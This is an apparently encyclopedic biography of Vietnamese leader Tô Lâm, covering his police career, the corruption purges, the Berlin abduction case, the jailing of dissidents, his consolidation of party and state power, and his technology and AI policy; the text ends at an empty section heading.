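# Tô Lâm: from police officer to leader of Vietnam's Communist Party

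## His career in the police ministry, 1974–2024

Tô Lâm, born on 10 July 1957, has been General Secretary of the Communist Party, the most powerful office in Vietnam, since August 2024. He has also been State President, the head of state, since 7 April 2026, and previously held that office from May to October 2024. He leads the party commission that directs the army and chairs party committees on corruption, on legal reform, and on science, technology and digital transformation (the government's name for moving administration, business and public services onto shared data and online systems). His earlier career was in the police. He entered a security school at seventeen, joined the Ministry of Public Security in 1979 and stayed for almost forty-five years, the last eight as minister.

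### Party, state and police

Vietnam has one legal party, which settles the main questions before the state acts on them. Every five years a congress of party delegates elects the Central Committee, which has 180 full members and 20 alternates. The Central Committee then elects the General Secretary and the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group. The Politburo elected in January 2026 has 19 members, according to *Brief biography of Party General Secretary and President To Lam* from VOV World, part of Vietnamese state radio.

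The state has its own offices alongside those of the party. The National Assembly, the legislature, elects the State President and the prime minister after the party has chosen the candidates. The State President represents the country, while the prime minister runs the government and its ministries. The same people often hold posts in both the party and the state, which complicates the lines of command. As a minister from 2016 to 2024, Tô Lâm answered to the prime minister, but he was also his colleague on the Politburo, and both men worked under General Secretary Nguyễn Phú Trọng.

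The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry for short, does far more than a European interior ministry's police force. Its *Role, functions, missions and organizational structure of the People’s Public Security Forces* (2025) lists twenty-one duties. The ministry investigates crime, gathers intelligence, runs the prisons, guards senior officials, controls who enters and leaves the country, fights fires, polices computer networks and keeps the national population database. It also advises the party on policy and must protect both the party and the "socialist regime".

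### Three decades in political protection

Tô Lâm's father, Tô Quyền, was a police colonel who worked in security at the party's wartime headquarters for the South and later directed the police of Hải Hưng province. According to the official account, Viet Nam News Agency's *Brief biography of Party General Secretary and State President To Lam* (2026), Tô Lâm studied at what is now the People's Security Academy from October 1974 to July 1979, then became an officer in the police ministry, which was called the Ministry of Home Affairs at the time. He joined the party in August 1981.

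He rose slowly, becoming deputy head of a division in December 1988, head of one in May 1990, a deputy director in June 1993 and a director in May 1997. According to VOV World, he started in Political Protection Department 1, became its deputy director, and later directed Political Protection Department 3.

"Political protection" is the branch of police work that guards the party's hold on power. In *Internal political security force celebrates 64th founding anniversary*, a report the ministry published while Tô Lâm was minister, Bao describes the closely related internal political security force as protecting the party, the socialist regime and national security. The army has a counterpart, whose officers look for "hostile forces, reactionary elements, and malicious individuals" who might subvert the army from inside, according to *Strengthening the work of internal political security protection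 in the Military* (National Defence Journal, 2026). The work thus covers disloyalty within the state's own ranks as well as dissent outside them. Political protection had high priority when Tô Lâm was a junior officer. In December 1980 the party leadership issued *Politburo Resolution No. 31-NQ/TW on the Protecting Political Security* in response to what it saw as a growing threat to the regime.

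*Vietnam's To Lam* (2026), a news agency profile in Free Malaysia Today, describes his old department more bluntly, as the one that monitors critics of the one-party state. It says he spent four decades there, but according to the official dates he could have spent only about three. In June 2006 he became a deputy director of the General Department of Security, the larger body above the political protection departments, and in April 2007 a major general. He took charge of General Department of Security I in February 2010, then became a lieutenant general that July and a deputy minister in August.

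Tô Lâm entered the Communist Party's Central Committee in January 2011 and the Politburo in January 2016. The National Assembly confirmed him as Minister of Public Security in April 2016, and he became a full general, the highest police rank, in January 2019.

### The corruption cases

Tô Lâm became minister as the party, under Nguyễn Phú Trọng, was starting its anti-corruption campaign. Trọng chaired the party committee that steered the campaign, and Tô Lâm was one of its deputy heads throughout his time as minister. He therefore sat on the committee that oversaw the major cases while his own detectives were investigating them.

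The campaign reached senior leaders such as Đinh La Thăng, a Politburo member and party secretary of Ho Chi Minh City, the country's largest city. The police investigated him for breaking economic management rules in his earlier job as chairman of PetroVietnam, the state oil and gas group, and he ended up with a 30-year prison sentence. Two former ministers of information later went to prison over a public investment deal and bribes, Nguyễn Bắc Son for life and Trương Minh Tuấn for 14 years. The police also arrested Nguyễn Đức Chung, the chairman of Hanoi's city government, for taking secret state documents.

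In 2022 the ministry investigated two scandals from the COVID-19 pandemic. In one, the company Việt Á had sold test kits at inflated prices and paid kickbacks to the officials who bought them. In the other, officials had taken bribes to issue permits for the "rescue" flights that brought stranded Vietnamese citizens home. Many officials went to prison in both cases, and the political consequences reached senior leaders in 2023 and 2024.

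Zachary Abuza, a Vietnam specialist at the National War College in Washington, argues that Tô Lâm used these corruption investigations to eliminate rivals for the post of General Secretary. He makes the argument in *The deepening ‘securitization’ of Vietnamese politics*, a May 2024 commentary for Radio Free Asia. The formal arrangements point to a more collective process. According to ISEAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore, the police ministry carried out the campaign alongside two party bodies, the Central Inspection Commission and the Central Internal Affairs Committee. All three worked under the party's direction, and Trọng received most of the credit within the party, which won him a third term in 2021.

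These accounts can be reconciled. Trọng could set the direction while the minister, whose officers held the files, influenced which cases went forward and when. The Internal Affairs body was also not much of an outside check on the police, since its head, Phan Đình Trạc, had served in the ministry from 1980 to 2005, as Abuza notes. But Abuza infers the motive from who lost power and who benefited, which is more plausible for the removals of 2023–24 than for the Thăng case, which came years before the succession was open.

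### The abduction of Trịnh Xuân Thanh

One corruption case became an international affair. Trịnh Xuân Thanh had run PetroVietnam's construction arm and was vice-chairman of Hậu Giang province when investigators began looking into him in 2016. He fled to Germany and applied for asylum. On 23 July 2017, a group of men dragged him and a female companion into a van in Berlin's Tiergarten park. He next appeared on Vietnamese television, saying he had come home to turn himself in.

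The party has maintained that Thanh returned voluntarily, according to DW's *Vietnamese man jailed over Berlin Cold War-style kidnapping* (2018). Courts in Hanoi gave him two life sentences. The German government called the episode a "scandalous violation" of its sovereignty.

German judges have rejected Vietnam's version twice. In July 2018 a Berlin court sentenced Long N.H., who had rented the van, to three years and ten months for espionage and aiding the unlawful detention. He had confessed, and the judges found that he knew what Hanoi's agents intended but was not one of the senior people directing them, DW reported. Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the conviction stand in BGH (2019), a decision on the legal consequences of abductions that violate international law. In January 2023 the Berlin court sentenced a second man, Lê Anh Tú, to five years. He denied the crime, and his lawyer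 said he had only been the driver. Prosecutors produced evidence that he had been in direct contact with Dương Minh Hưng, a Vietnamese police lieutenant general who had come to Berlin to lead the operation, according to Radio Free Asia's *German court sentences second person in Vietnam kidnapping case*.

Tô Lâm's connection to the case begins with Thanh's departure from the European Union. On 26 July 2017, three days after the abduction, he met the Slovak interior minister, Robert Kaliňák, at the Hotel Bôrik, a government-owned hotel in Bratislava. The talks lasted 40 minutes, and Kaliňák broke off a holiday in Austria for them, according to *8 Vietnamese people involved in kidnapping Trinh Xuan Thanh prosecuted by Slovakia* (2024), an article from a Vietnamese-language outlet in Berlin. Slovakia then lent the Vietnamese delegation a government plane to Moscow. At the second trial, the prosecution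 said Lê Anh Tú had driven in the convoy that took the two captives from Brno, in the Czech Republic, to the Hotel Bôrik.

Kováč (2022) writes in *Corruption in Vietnamese abduction scandal investigated by police* that a German investigator told the court the Vietnamese side had arranged the meeting to get Thanh out. Kováč also quotes Thanh's lawyer, who said that the first verdict already described the route through Bratislava and Moscow on a Slovak government plane. To get permission to cross Polish airspace, Slovakia had told Poland that Kaliňák was on board, although he was not.

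The Slovak side of the case has gone back and forth for years:

- In May 2018 the Interior Ministry said that it had provided the plane because the delegation changed its itinerary at the last moment and Tô Lâm had a programme in Moscow, as The Slovak Spectator (2018) reported. The ministry also worried that the Vietnamese might have misused the aircraft.
- Vietnam's ambassador told Slovakia that Thanh had never been in the country, according to RTVS's *Vietnamese ambassador confirms no Slovak involvement in abduction*.
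- In October 2018 the newspaper Denník N wrote that two Slovak police officers had testified to seeing a Vietnamese man dragged onto the plane. The news agency report TASR's *Prosecutor* relayed the claim.
- In March 2021 the general prosecutor told parliament that there was no evidence that anyone had brought Thanh to Slovakia.
- In April 2024 Slovak media reported charges against eight Vietnamese, among them a former adviser to Prime Minister Robert Fico. Tô Lâm was not named as a defendant.
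- In June 2025 the supervising prosecutor declared the charges that a crime agency investigator had brought in the case unlawful in their entirety, according to TASR's *Prosecutor's Office* (2025).

Kaliňák has always denied helping. Blancke (2026) points out in *Hanoi's Long Reach in Berlin* that no German court has established Tô Lâm's personal criminal liability. The case against him is circumstantial but not weak. If the German account of the flight is right, the kidnappers put their captive on a plane that a foreign government had lent to Tô Lâm's delegation, and one of his generals had led the operation. It is hard to see how he could have been unaware of it. The Vietnamese government has never explained how Thanh travelled home.

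### Journalists and dissidents

At home, the ministry under Tô Lâm continued the political policing in which he had made his career. In September 2017, Phạm Đoan Trang, one of the country's best-known independent journalists, secretly published *Politics for the Common People*, a primer on ideas such as democracy and the rule of law. According to the foreword of her *Politics of a Police State*, the English summary of two of her books, police took her from her mother's house in February 2018 to question her about the primer, and questioned her again in March. She went into hiding and wrote a handbook for the families of prisoners. Police arrested her in October 2020, and a court later sentenced her to nine years in prison.

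The state charged her with "anti-state propaganda". An article of Vietnam's penal code makes it a crime to make, store or circulate material against the Socialist Republic, and pro-government websites had urged the authorities to use it against her before the arrest. One of them argued that the handbook steered prisoners' relatives towards subversion. The ministry's functions include fighting the "plots and activities of hostile forces", a mandate so broad that a textbook can become a security matter. Reporters Without Borders, which had given her its press freedom award, calls the charge purely political in *One year into his rule, Vietnamese leader To Lam continues his all-out* (2025).

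In November 2021, while Tô Lâm was in Britain for the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow, a video showed the celebrity chef known as Salt Bae feeding him gold-covered steak in London. Reported prices range from just over $1,000 to $2,000. Vietnam's income per head that year was $3,756. Bùi Tuấn Lâm, a rights activist who sold noodles in the city of Đà Nẵng, posted a parody in which he imitated the chef's flourish while sprinkling spring onions. He later received five and a half years in prison.

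The sentence came about eighteen months after the parody, although Human Rights Watch's *Beware of Vietnam's New Authoritarian President* (2024) presents it as following shortly after. The court convicted him of the same propaganda offence for a longer run of posts and videos, so the official case did not rest on the parody. Critics reply that the offence is so broad that police can pick a target first and find the posts afterwards, and nothing in the wording of the law prevents that.

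Human Rights Watch counted 164 political prisoners in June 2024 and found that courts had convicted 147 of them while Tô Lâm was minister. That proportion is of little use for comparing him with his predecessors, because people sentenced before 2016 had had more time to finish their terms and drop out of the count. The absolute number is harder to discount, as is the Reporters Without Borders figure of more than 70 journalists imprisoned since 2016. Both groups also point to the 2018 cybersecurity law, which his ministry drafted and which they regard as an instrument of censorship, and to the blogger Trương Duy Nhất, who disappeared in Bangkok in 2019 and reappeared in a Vietnamese prison. Hanoi maintains that it holds no political prisoners, only people who have broken the law.

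### Cutting the ministry's own structure

Tô Lâm also reorganised the ministry. Until 2018, "general departments" stood between the minister and the departments that did the work. Each had its own leadership, staff and generals, and he had run one of them in 2010. In August 2018 the ministry abolished all six, and the remaining departments reported directly to the minister and his deputies. By the official count, it also cut nearly 60 department-level units and nearly 300 divisions below them.

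As part of the reform, the government also decided to station full-time police officers in the communes, the lowest tier of administration, where part-time local forces had previously kept order. The reform was therefore not simply a reduction of the police, since it shortened the minister's chain of command and expanded the ministry's presence in the villages. In the same years, the ministry came to manage the national population database and, later, the identity app VNeID.

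The government later called the reorganisation important experience for its wider reform of the state. In a similar reorganisation after he became General Secretary, Vietnam merged ministries, cut its provinces and cities from 63 to 34 and abolished the district level. He left the ministry on 22 May 2024, when the National Assembly elected him State President. Two weeks later one of his deputies, Lương Tam Quang, took over as minister.

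## How he became party leader and State President, 2024–2026

Tô Lâm left the police ministry to become State President in May 2024, after two State Presidents had resigned in the previous sixteen months. About ten weeks later he also became party leader. By then the anti-corruption campaign, which his detectives had helped carry out, had removed much of the senior leadership.

### The leaders who fell

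Tran (2024), in *Governance and Power Consolidation under Nguyen Phu Trong*, counts seven Politburo members whom the party forced out after its 2021 congress. The table covers all of them except Trần Tuấn Anh. It also includes Vũ Đức Đam, a deputy prime minister who left at the same time as Phạm Bình Minh.

| Leader | Office | Left | Reason the party gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phạm Bình Minh, Vũ Đức Đam | Deputy prime ministers | January 2023 | None in the first announcement |
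| Nguyễn Xuân Phúc | State President | 17 January 2023 | Political responsibility for officials' wrongdoing while he was prime minister |
| Võ Văn Thưởng | State President | 20 March 2024 | Broke rules on members' conduct and on setting an example |
| Vương Đình Huệ | National Assembly chairman | 26 April 2024 | The same |
| Trương Thị Mai | Permanent member of the Secretariat, in effect the party's deputy leader | 16 May 2024 | Violated party regulations |
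| Đinh Tiến Dũng | Politburo member, until then party chief of Hanoi | 21 June 2024 | Broke conduct and working rules as finance minister |

The departures of 2023 followed the test-kit and repatriation-flight scandals. The party did not explain why it let the two deputy prime ministers go, according to The Investor's *Two deputy prime ministers to leave their positions*, but McCarthy's *Vietnam* (2023) reports that they accepted vicarious responsibility for the scandals. When Phúc resigned, the Central Committee itself linked his departure to the scandals, holding him responsible for the offences of many officials, including two deputy prime ministers, according to Việt Nam News' *Party Central Committee relieves Nguyễn Xuân Phúc of Presidency, Party positions* (2023).

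In 2024 the party's explanations for its leaders' departures became vaguer. Its statements on Thưởng, in VietnamPlus' *Party Central Committee agrees to let Vo Van Thuong cease holding positions*, and on Huệ, in Hanoi Times' *Party Central Committee accepts National Assembly Chairman's resignation*, are almost identical, and neither specifies what the man did. CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia* (2024) reports that analysts traced Thưởng's fall to a bribery case involving Phúc Sơn, a property developer.

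By mid-May 2024, two of the country's four highest offices were vacant and the Politburo had shrunk from 18 members to 12 (The Diplomat, 2024). Dũng left the Politburo a month after Tô Lâm became State President (Quang Minh, *Dinh Tien Dung leaves Vietnam Party Politburo*, 2024). In July 2025 the Central Committee, chaired by Tô Lâm, stripped Phúc, Thưởng and Huệ of all their party positions, although they had already resigned (Việt Nam News, *Former Presidents, former National Assembly chair stripped of all Party positions*, 2025).

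### From one office to both

The Central Committee nominated Tô Lâm for the presidency on 18 May 2024. The next day the National Assembly announced that he would also remain police minister. No one had held both posts since the country's reunification in 1976. But on 21 May the Assembly said it would relieve him of the ministry. On 22 May, 472 of the 473 deputies present voted for him as president, and one cast a blank ballot.

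On 18 July the party put him in charge of its central work because Trọng was ill. Trọng died the next day, and on 3 August the Central Committee elected Tô Lâm General Secretary. He was also State President until 21 October, when Lương Cường, an army general, succeeded him. Tô Lâm had come under pressure to give up the presidency, according to DW's *Is Vietnam becoming more like China?* (2026). Vu, Nguyen and Guarascio (2026) observed in *Vietnam's top leader To Lam consolidates power, gets China-style mandate*, for Reuters, that he kept travelling and meeting foreign leaders much as if he were still president.

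The 14th Party Congress met from 19 to 23 January 2026. The party had shortened the timetable, which The Irish Times' *Global Briefing* (2026) described as a sign that few opposed his re-election. On the last day, all 180 full members of the new Central Committee voted to give him another five years as party leader, according to The Star's *To Lam pledges more reforms as he wins new term* (2026). The party settled its nomination for the presidency at the end of March. On 7 April, the National Assembly unanimously elected him president and chose Lê Minh Hưng, a former central bank governor, as prime minister.

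### Party rules and police files

According to the party, the bodies entitled to choose a leader did so under written rules. The formal record supports this account. The Central Committee nominated or elected him at each step, and the National Assembly voted after the party had decided. Tran, a researcher at Amnesty International, describes how extensive those rules had become under Trọng. A 2014 decision governed nominations, a 2020 instruction made nominators answerable for the people they put forward, and a 2021 regulation set out the grounds for dismissal. The party also formally directed the anti-corruption campaign.

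The best evidence for this account comes from May 2024, when the party filled four empty seats on the Politburo. According to Tran's private sources, the Politburo first voted to shorten a long list of nominees, and neither of the two from Tô Lâm's police ministry got through. The four who did were already members of the Secretariat, which handles the party's daily business. In the same week, Tô Lâm had to give up the ministry. If he had been able to dictate appointments by threatening investigations, this would have been a good time to do it.

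Many analysts nevertheless agree with Abuza that command of the investigators decided the succession. In Fulcrum's *To Lam's Consolidation of Power*, Le Hong Hiep of ISEAS adds that Tô Lâm kept his influence over the ministry after he left it. The ministry's power to investigate gives him leverage over officials and other leaders, which neutralised opposition.

Several facts fit Hiep's account. The campaign left the police ministry and the central party largely untouched, and officials from provinces with strong central networks, including Tô Lâm's home province of Hưng Yên, were less likely to be punished, as Nguyen Khac Giang found in work summarised by ISEAS. In May 2023, before most of the vacancies existed, Nguyen Khac Giang (2023) wrote that the campaign was strengthening the internal affairs institutions and might affect the succession. This forecast carries more weight than an explanation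 fitted to the result, although it concerned institutions and not Tô Lâm's intentions.

The appointments since then are harder to interpret. Politicians from Hưng Yên, which has 3.5 per cent of the population, hold 20 of the 200 Central Committee seats, and Hiep treats this as a sign of a dominant home-province faction. But politicians from Ninh Bình, another northern province, hold 24, according to Giang's *Vietnam's Reconfigured Leadership*, published by Fulcrum. The police ministry has a modest share of the seats. The ministry lists seven of its leaders on the committee in *Seven leaders of Ministry of Public Security elected*. Giang counts 14 police officers among the 180 full members, presumably by including those below the ministry's top leadership, and 32 members from the army. Together the two forces hold about 26 per cent, compared with 41.9 per cent in 1986. Giang thinks people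 from the ministry now hold more valuable posts, such as provincial party leaderships and the chairs of party commissions.

The party deliberates in secret, so Tô Lâm's motive can only be inferred. The Central Committee attributed the findings against Thưởng and Huệ to its Inspection Commission and to unnamed "relevant" agencies, so the role of the police in those two cases is unclear. Unanimous votes are also weak evidence for the party's account, because the bargaining takes place before the vote and the ballot has only one name.

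Huệ had risen with Trọng's support, and Tran takes his removal as a sign that closeness to the leader gave no immunity. But his removal would also make sense if someone other than Trọng had helped choose the targets. The more modest version of the analysts' claim seems well supported: the rules governed how the party chose, but the campaign had left it fewer people to choose from, and Tô Lâm's ministry was central to the campaign.

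### One man in two offices

For decades the party tried to have different people hold its highest offices. Under the "four pillars" custom, the General Secretary, the State President, the prime minister and the chair of the National Assembly shared authority, with the General Secretary as first among equals. In September 2025 the party briefly added a fifth pillar by raising the rank of the Secretariat's permanent member. Sharing power this way made it harder for one leader to dominate the rest, though it was not a separation of powers, since all the office-holders belonged to the same party.

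The custom had exceptions. Trọng held both posts from 2018 to 2021, after a president died in office, and Tô Lâm held both for a few months in 2024. Hai Hong Nguyen's *Can Vietnam's powerful new leadership deliver its development goals?* (2026) points out that both cases filled a vacancy. In 2026, for the first time since the economic reforms of the 1980s, the party gave one person both offices from the start of a term. Other communist states had combined the posts long before. Radio Free Asia's *Việt Nam* (2024) listed China, North Korea, Cuba and Laos, and asked why Vietnam still had not.

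The main argument for concentrating authority, which Hiep makes, is that leaders can adopt and carry out policy faster with fewer rival factions to obstruct them. During Trọng's campaign, officials reportedly put off decisions because any signature might later lead to an investigation. Hiep argues that those close to Tô Lâm are now more willing to act because they have political protection. Since August 2024, the authorities have licensed or restarted many delayed property and infrastructure projects.

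This benefit is real, but it depends on the patron. An official who dares to sign because a powerful patron protects him is safe only as long as the patron wants him to be, and a dishonest official can enjoy the same protection. Hiep also warns that the police ministry and businesses linked to it are using Tô Lâm's dominance to expand their economic reach, and that the risk of cronyism is growing.

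The argument against concentrating power is that a leader whom nobody can contradict will make bigger mistakes and find out about them later. Hiep foresees an "echo chamber", and a struggle over the succession if Tô Lâm falls ill or retires. Giang adds that the new prime minister has never led a province and has a thinner political network than his predecessor. He also has six deputies, up from four. Provincial leaders who owe their jobs to the same network are less likely to object to orders from the centre. RANE's *Vietnam's Lam Makes History by Assuming Dual Role of Party Leader* (2026) likewise predicts better coordination, but also weaker institutional checks and distortions in how officials carry out policy.

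Tô Lâm's power still has some limits. The defence minister is now also a deputy prime minister, and a conservative faction led by the army distrusts the reform agenda, according to Associated Press' *Vietnam leader To Lam consolidates power as country targets 10% growth* (2026). The army also has extensive business interests to defend against the police. Before his re-election, Tô Lâm issued a directive stressing the leading role of state-owned companies, which Vu and colleagues describe as an attempt to reassure traditionalists. So he was still bargaining at least until January 2026. Hunter Marston, an analyst at the Institute for Global Affairs, told DW that Vietnam has seen nothing like Xi Jinping's removal of senior generals in China.

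In August 2026, Tô Lâm chaired the first meeting of a committee that will consider amending the party's statutes, according to Việt Nam News' *Party Statutes must be practical, future-ready* (2026).

### The restructuring of 2024–25

The reorganisation of the state is the best available test of both arguments. On 5 November 2024, two weeks after handing the presidency to Lương Cường, Tô Lâm published an article in the party journal *Communist Review* calling for a leaner and more effective apparatus. A Central Committee resolution had already called for streamlining in 2017, and officials had discussed merging provinces, districts and communes many times without getting far.

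This time the party set up a steering committee within days. By March 2025 it had largely finished merging and closing central party, parliamentary and government bodies. Every ministry except Defence turned its general departments into ordinary departments, as Tô Lâm had done in the police in 2018. On 28 February the party leadership ordered work on merging provinces, abolishing districts and drafting the constitutional amendments these changes would need. The police closed their district offices the next day. The provincial mergers and the abolition of districts followed later in 2025.

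The Associated Press reports that "tens of thousands" of public-sector jobs were cut, which is a safer figure than the roughly 150,000 given in *Vietnam's To Lam Elected President, Unifying Party and State Power*, an article from the news aggregator Particle News. That article also says that eight ministries or agencies were cut.

The speed of the restructuring supports the argument for concentrated authority. The collective leadership had agreed on the policy but did little to carry it out, while Tô Lâm reorganised the central bodies in about four months. But the episode does little to justify having one person as both party leader and State President. Tô Lâm carried out the restructuring while another man was State President, and Trọng held both offices for more than two years without getting the 2017 resolution carried out. Tô Lâm succeeded because he was party leader and was determined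 to use that position, at a time when potential opponents had gone or were keeping quiet.

The checks weakened in communes and districts but held better in the provinces. The February order temporarily suspended commune and district party congresses, so local members lost their regular forum just as the leadership was deciding whether to keep their districts. The number of provinces fell by 46 per cent, but Giang finds that local and provincial seats on the Central Committee fell by only about 10 per cent. The party chose not to cut the seats in proportion, which looks like its old habit of compensating those who stand to lose.

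Reports of disruption are less precise than the counts of provinces and ministries. Vu and colleagues write that Tô Lâm's moves "at times unsettled the administration and businesses", but that he has been flexible in carrying them out. Giang expects friction in the provinces, where the party has brought in leaders from outside who must learn local conditions while their administrations are being rebuilt. In April 2026 Hai Hong Nguyen wrote that the leadership still had to consolidate the reforms and address skill shortages and bureaucratic inefficiency.

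## His case for growth through technology, and his views on AI

Tô Lâm wants Vietnam to become a high-income country by 2045, a hundred years after its declaration of independence. He argues that cheap labour and exports are not enough to get it there, so growth must come from science, innovation and data, and the party must drive the change. He made this argument his main economic theme within five months of becoming General Secretary, and AI became a growing part of it in 2026.

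### From cheap labour to productivity

Vietnam long relied on a growth model of low wages, contract manufacturing for foreign companies and heavy investment, which made it a manufacturing hub and lifted millions of people out of poverty. The country reached upper middle-income status in 2025, according to *Party resolution sets roadmap for renewing national development model*, a report by the state news agency VNA. But when Tô Lâm gave his instructions for a new development policy in 2026, VNA wrote that the old model "has run out of road", in a report carried by Vietnam Law Magazine as *Top leader unveils people-centred vision for new development model*.

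In January 2025, Tô Lâm called science, technology, innovation and digital transformation the "golden key" that would get Vietnam out of the middle-income trap, according to VGP's *Science and technology* (2025), from the government's news portal. Economists say a country is in this trap when, as it gets richer, its workers become too expensive to compete with those of poorer countries, while its companies are still not productive enough to compete with those of richer ones.

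The party congress of January 2026 set a target of at least 10 per cent growth a year from 2026 to 2030. "We must achieve double-digit growth to reach the set goals," Tô Lâm said, as the Associated Press reported. Five years of 10 per cent growth would make the economy 61 per cent larger, while five years at the 2025 rate of 8 per cent would make it 47 per cent larger. Vietnam's population is ageing, so adding workers will become harder, and Tô Lâm is counting on getting more out of the workers and capital the country already has.

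Finally, Tô Lâm argues that the party must lead. He calls the programme an obligatory path and wants every party organisation to treat it as regular political work rather than leave it to specialist agencies. In January 2025 he told officials that the party had treated science as a revolution since its fourth congress in 1976 and had issued many resolutions on it, according to the newspaper Báo Đà Nẵng. Yet at the end of 2024 the Politburo found that progress was slow and that Vietnam had no core technologies of its own. If the problem is in carrying out policy, that is a reason for the party to lead, because it alone can give orders to every ministry and province at once.

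The first two steps are conventional development economics. The third is harder to defend, because the party was also in charge during the decades when its resolutions on science achieved too little.

### Resolution 57 and the committee he chairs

Tô Lâm signed Resolution 57 for the Politburo on 22 December 2024. The full text, in VnEconomy's *Politburo's Resolution on science and technology, innovation, and digital transformation* (2024), treats data as a main means of production and puts legal and administrative reform first. Officials are to give up the attitude of "if you can't manage it, then ban it". The state is to accept risk and delay in research and to exempt companies testing new technologies from liability for losses with objective causes. The resolution describes cybersecurity and national sovereignty online as an "inseparable requirement" of the effort.

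Its main targets are numerical:

| Measure | By 2030 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital economy | At least 30% of GDP | 50% of GDP |
| Share of growth from total factor productivity | Over 55% | None given |
| High-tech goods | At least 50% of exports | None given |
| Research and development spending | 2% of GDP | None given |
| State budget for science, innovation and digital transformation | At least 3% a year | None given |
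| Research workforce | 12 per 10,000 people | None given |
| AI research and development | Top three in Southeast Asia | None given |
| World ranking | Top 50 for digital competitiveness and e-government | Top 30 for innovation and digital transformation |
| Technology companies at the level of advanced countries | At least five | At least ten |

The productivity target is the most demanding. Total factor productivity is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a year and productivity accounts for 55 per cent of that, productivity has to rise by 5.5 per cent a year, which is very fast for any country. The export target is much easier to meet without changing the old model, because a phone assembled in a foreign-owned factory counts as a high-tech export even if its design and chips come from abroad.

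On 13 January 2025 the party held a national conference to launch the resolution. Tô Lâm called it a "Resolution to liberate scientific thinking" and said it did not replace the earlier ones. According to VOV's *Party leader To Lam orders removing obstacles to science-technology development* (2025), he said Vietnam had no choice but to give priority to science and technology. He wanted the necessary laws and policies finished that year, and asked for better terms on citizenship, income and housing to attract foreign experts and Vietnamese living abroad.

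At the conference, the Politburo announced the steering committee that he chairs. It had 19 members, including the prime minister as a deputy head and the ministers of defence, public security and finance, according to the news site VietNamNet. The committee proposes policies to the Politburo, reviews laws and supervises how party bodies carry out the programme. It can also direct party committees to take strict action against organisations and members who delay or obstruct the work.

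This last power is hard to reconcile with the resolution's tolerance of risk. An official who backs an uncertain project may look like one causing a delay, at least until the project succeeds. He is safer sticking to tasks he can finish on schedule.

### From digital transformation to AI

The programme soon merged with the restructuring of government. After Vietnam abolished its districts, the provinces had to deal directly with the communes, and in July 2025 Tô Lâm said digital transformation must be the "central nervous system" linking them, according to *Science, technology, innovation, and digital transformation key to administrative reform* (2025). VietnamPlus' *Party chief outlines guidance for science, technology, digital transformation development for 2026* reported that for 2026 he wanted the state to be the first customer for Vietnamese technology. The January congress then prioritised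 semiconductors and AI among the strategic industries, according to Vietnam's Consulate General in Shanghai.

In June 2026 Tô Lâm told the officials drafting a new resolution on development to look beyond ordinary digital transformation. Tuổi Trẻ's *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước Tô Lâm kết luận* (2026) and VOV's *Vietnam to build new development model powered by science and innovation* (2026) both reported that he wanted policy to prepare for autonomous robots, synthetic biology, quantum computing and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to VOV, he said these technologies could fundamentally change economies and labour markets, and Vietnam should be ready to seize the opportunities. He wanted the state to invest in high-performance computing and to share the risks of companies that turn research into products.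 At an earlier session, on 4 June, he said social governance should rely increasingly on digital platforms, data and AI, according to VietnamPlus.

The Central Committee approved the resolution at a five-day meeting that ended on 24 July. Tô Lâm signed it four days later as Resolution 19, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Nghị quyết Hội nghị Trung ương 3 khóa XIV* (2026). It names AI as a main driver of growth, alongside science, innovation and digital transformation, whereas Resolution 57 had listed AI as one of many strategic technologies. Vietnam is to lay the foundations of the new model by 2030, largely complete the transition by 2035 and have the model fully in place by 2045. The Politburo added an action programme of 51 tasks and 40 targets. The first guiding principle is the party's "comprehensive, absolute, and direct leadership", which shows that Tô Lâm expects a technological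 economy to do little to loosen party control.

On 28 August, Prime Minister Lê Minh Hưng approved a national AI strategy, which the Ministry of Science and Technology announced the same day. Its targets for 2030 include AI accounting for about 6 per cent of GDP and bringing in about $5 billion of exports a year, according to Việt Nam News' *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026). Other targets are for 60 per cent of companies to use AI and for every public employee to use it at least weekly. Even in today's economy of roughly $500 billion, 6 per cent would be $30 billion, or six times the export target. The strategy therefore depends mainly on Vietnamese companies and offices using AI, and much less on selling it abroad. A ministry could meet the target for public employees without improving its work, because the target measures only how often they use AI.

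### What he has said about AI

Tô Lâm gave his most detailed remarks on AI on 25 June 2026, at a steering committee meeting on digital transformation in the party and the state. He called for a proactive but cautious approach, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le dirigeant Tô Lâm appelle à accélérer la transformation numérique* (2026). He described AI as a support tool that should make work more efficient but never replace human responsibility for decisions. Dân trí's *Tổng Bí thư, Chủ tịch nước* (2026) reported that he also said AI should never replace human authority, and its headline quoted him as saying the use of AI needs control. He wanted national security, cybersecurity and data protection built into AI systems from the design stage. According to the official conclusion reported by VietNamNet, he also preferred shared, centralised AI models to separate purchases by each agency,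 which would waste money.

These rules for officials who use AI make clear who must answer for a decision. But a clerk with hundreds of files to process can approve whatever the software recommends and still be officially responsible for the decision. The reports of the meeting do not mention any measure to prevent this.

Three weeks earlier, on 5 June, he had met Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, in Hanoi. He asked Schmidt and the AI experts with him to keep helping Vietnam shape its vision, policies and "AI ecosystem", and to connect it with investment funds, technology companies and research institutions. Schmidt described projects already under way with Vietnamese partners, including a national AI model called Tapestry, a data project for industrial production and AI in schools, according to Việt Nam News' *Top leader seeks global support for Việt Nam's AI ecosystem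 development* (2026). Resolution 57 aims for gradual self-reliance in strategic technologies, but it also calls for Vietnam to absorb the world's best technology quickly. The meeting shows how far the country still is from self-reliance, since its leader asked an American executive for help with policy as well as money.

On 25 August he said that AI in schools should push students to think more deeply and reason better, not do their thinking for them. Teachers' role would change but not shrink. As machines deliver more of the information, teachers should guide students' reasoning, spot their talents and help them use knowledge responsibly, according to Việt Nam News' *AI will reshape teachers' role, not replace them* (2026). This is his most specific account of what AI should leave to people. It is close to his view of the civil service, where AI would also assist people but leave the judgement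 to them.

He has also described AI as a contest between countries. According to Vietnam's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said in remarks on cooperation with India that AI, semiconductors and other new technologies were transforming production and growth. He also said that the countries able to master knowledge and technology would be best placed to make breakthroughs.

In these statements, he does not address the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced AI system or that such a system could cause a catastrophe. His demand that Vietnam prepare for AGI comes closest, because warnings about these risks are often about AGI, but he treated it as an economic change the country must be ready for. When he speaks of control, he means control over how officials use AI and over the security of the state's data.

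### The AI law and the calls to slow down

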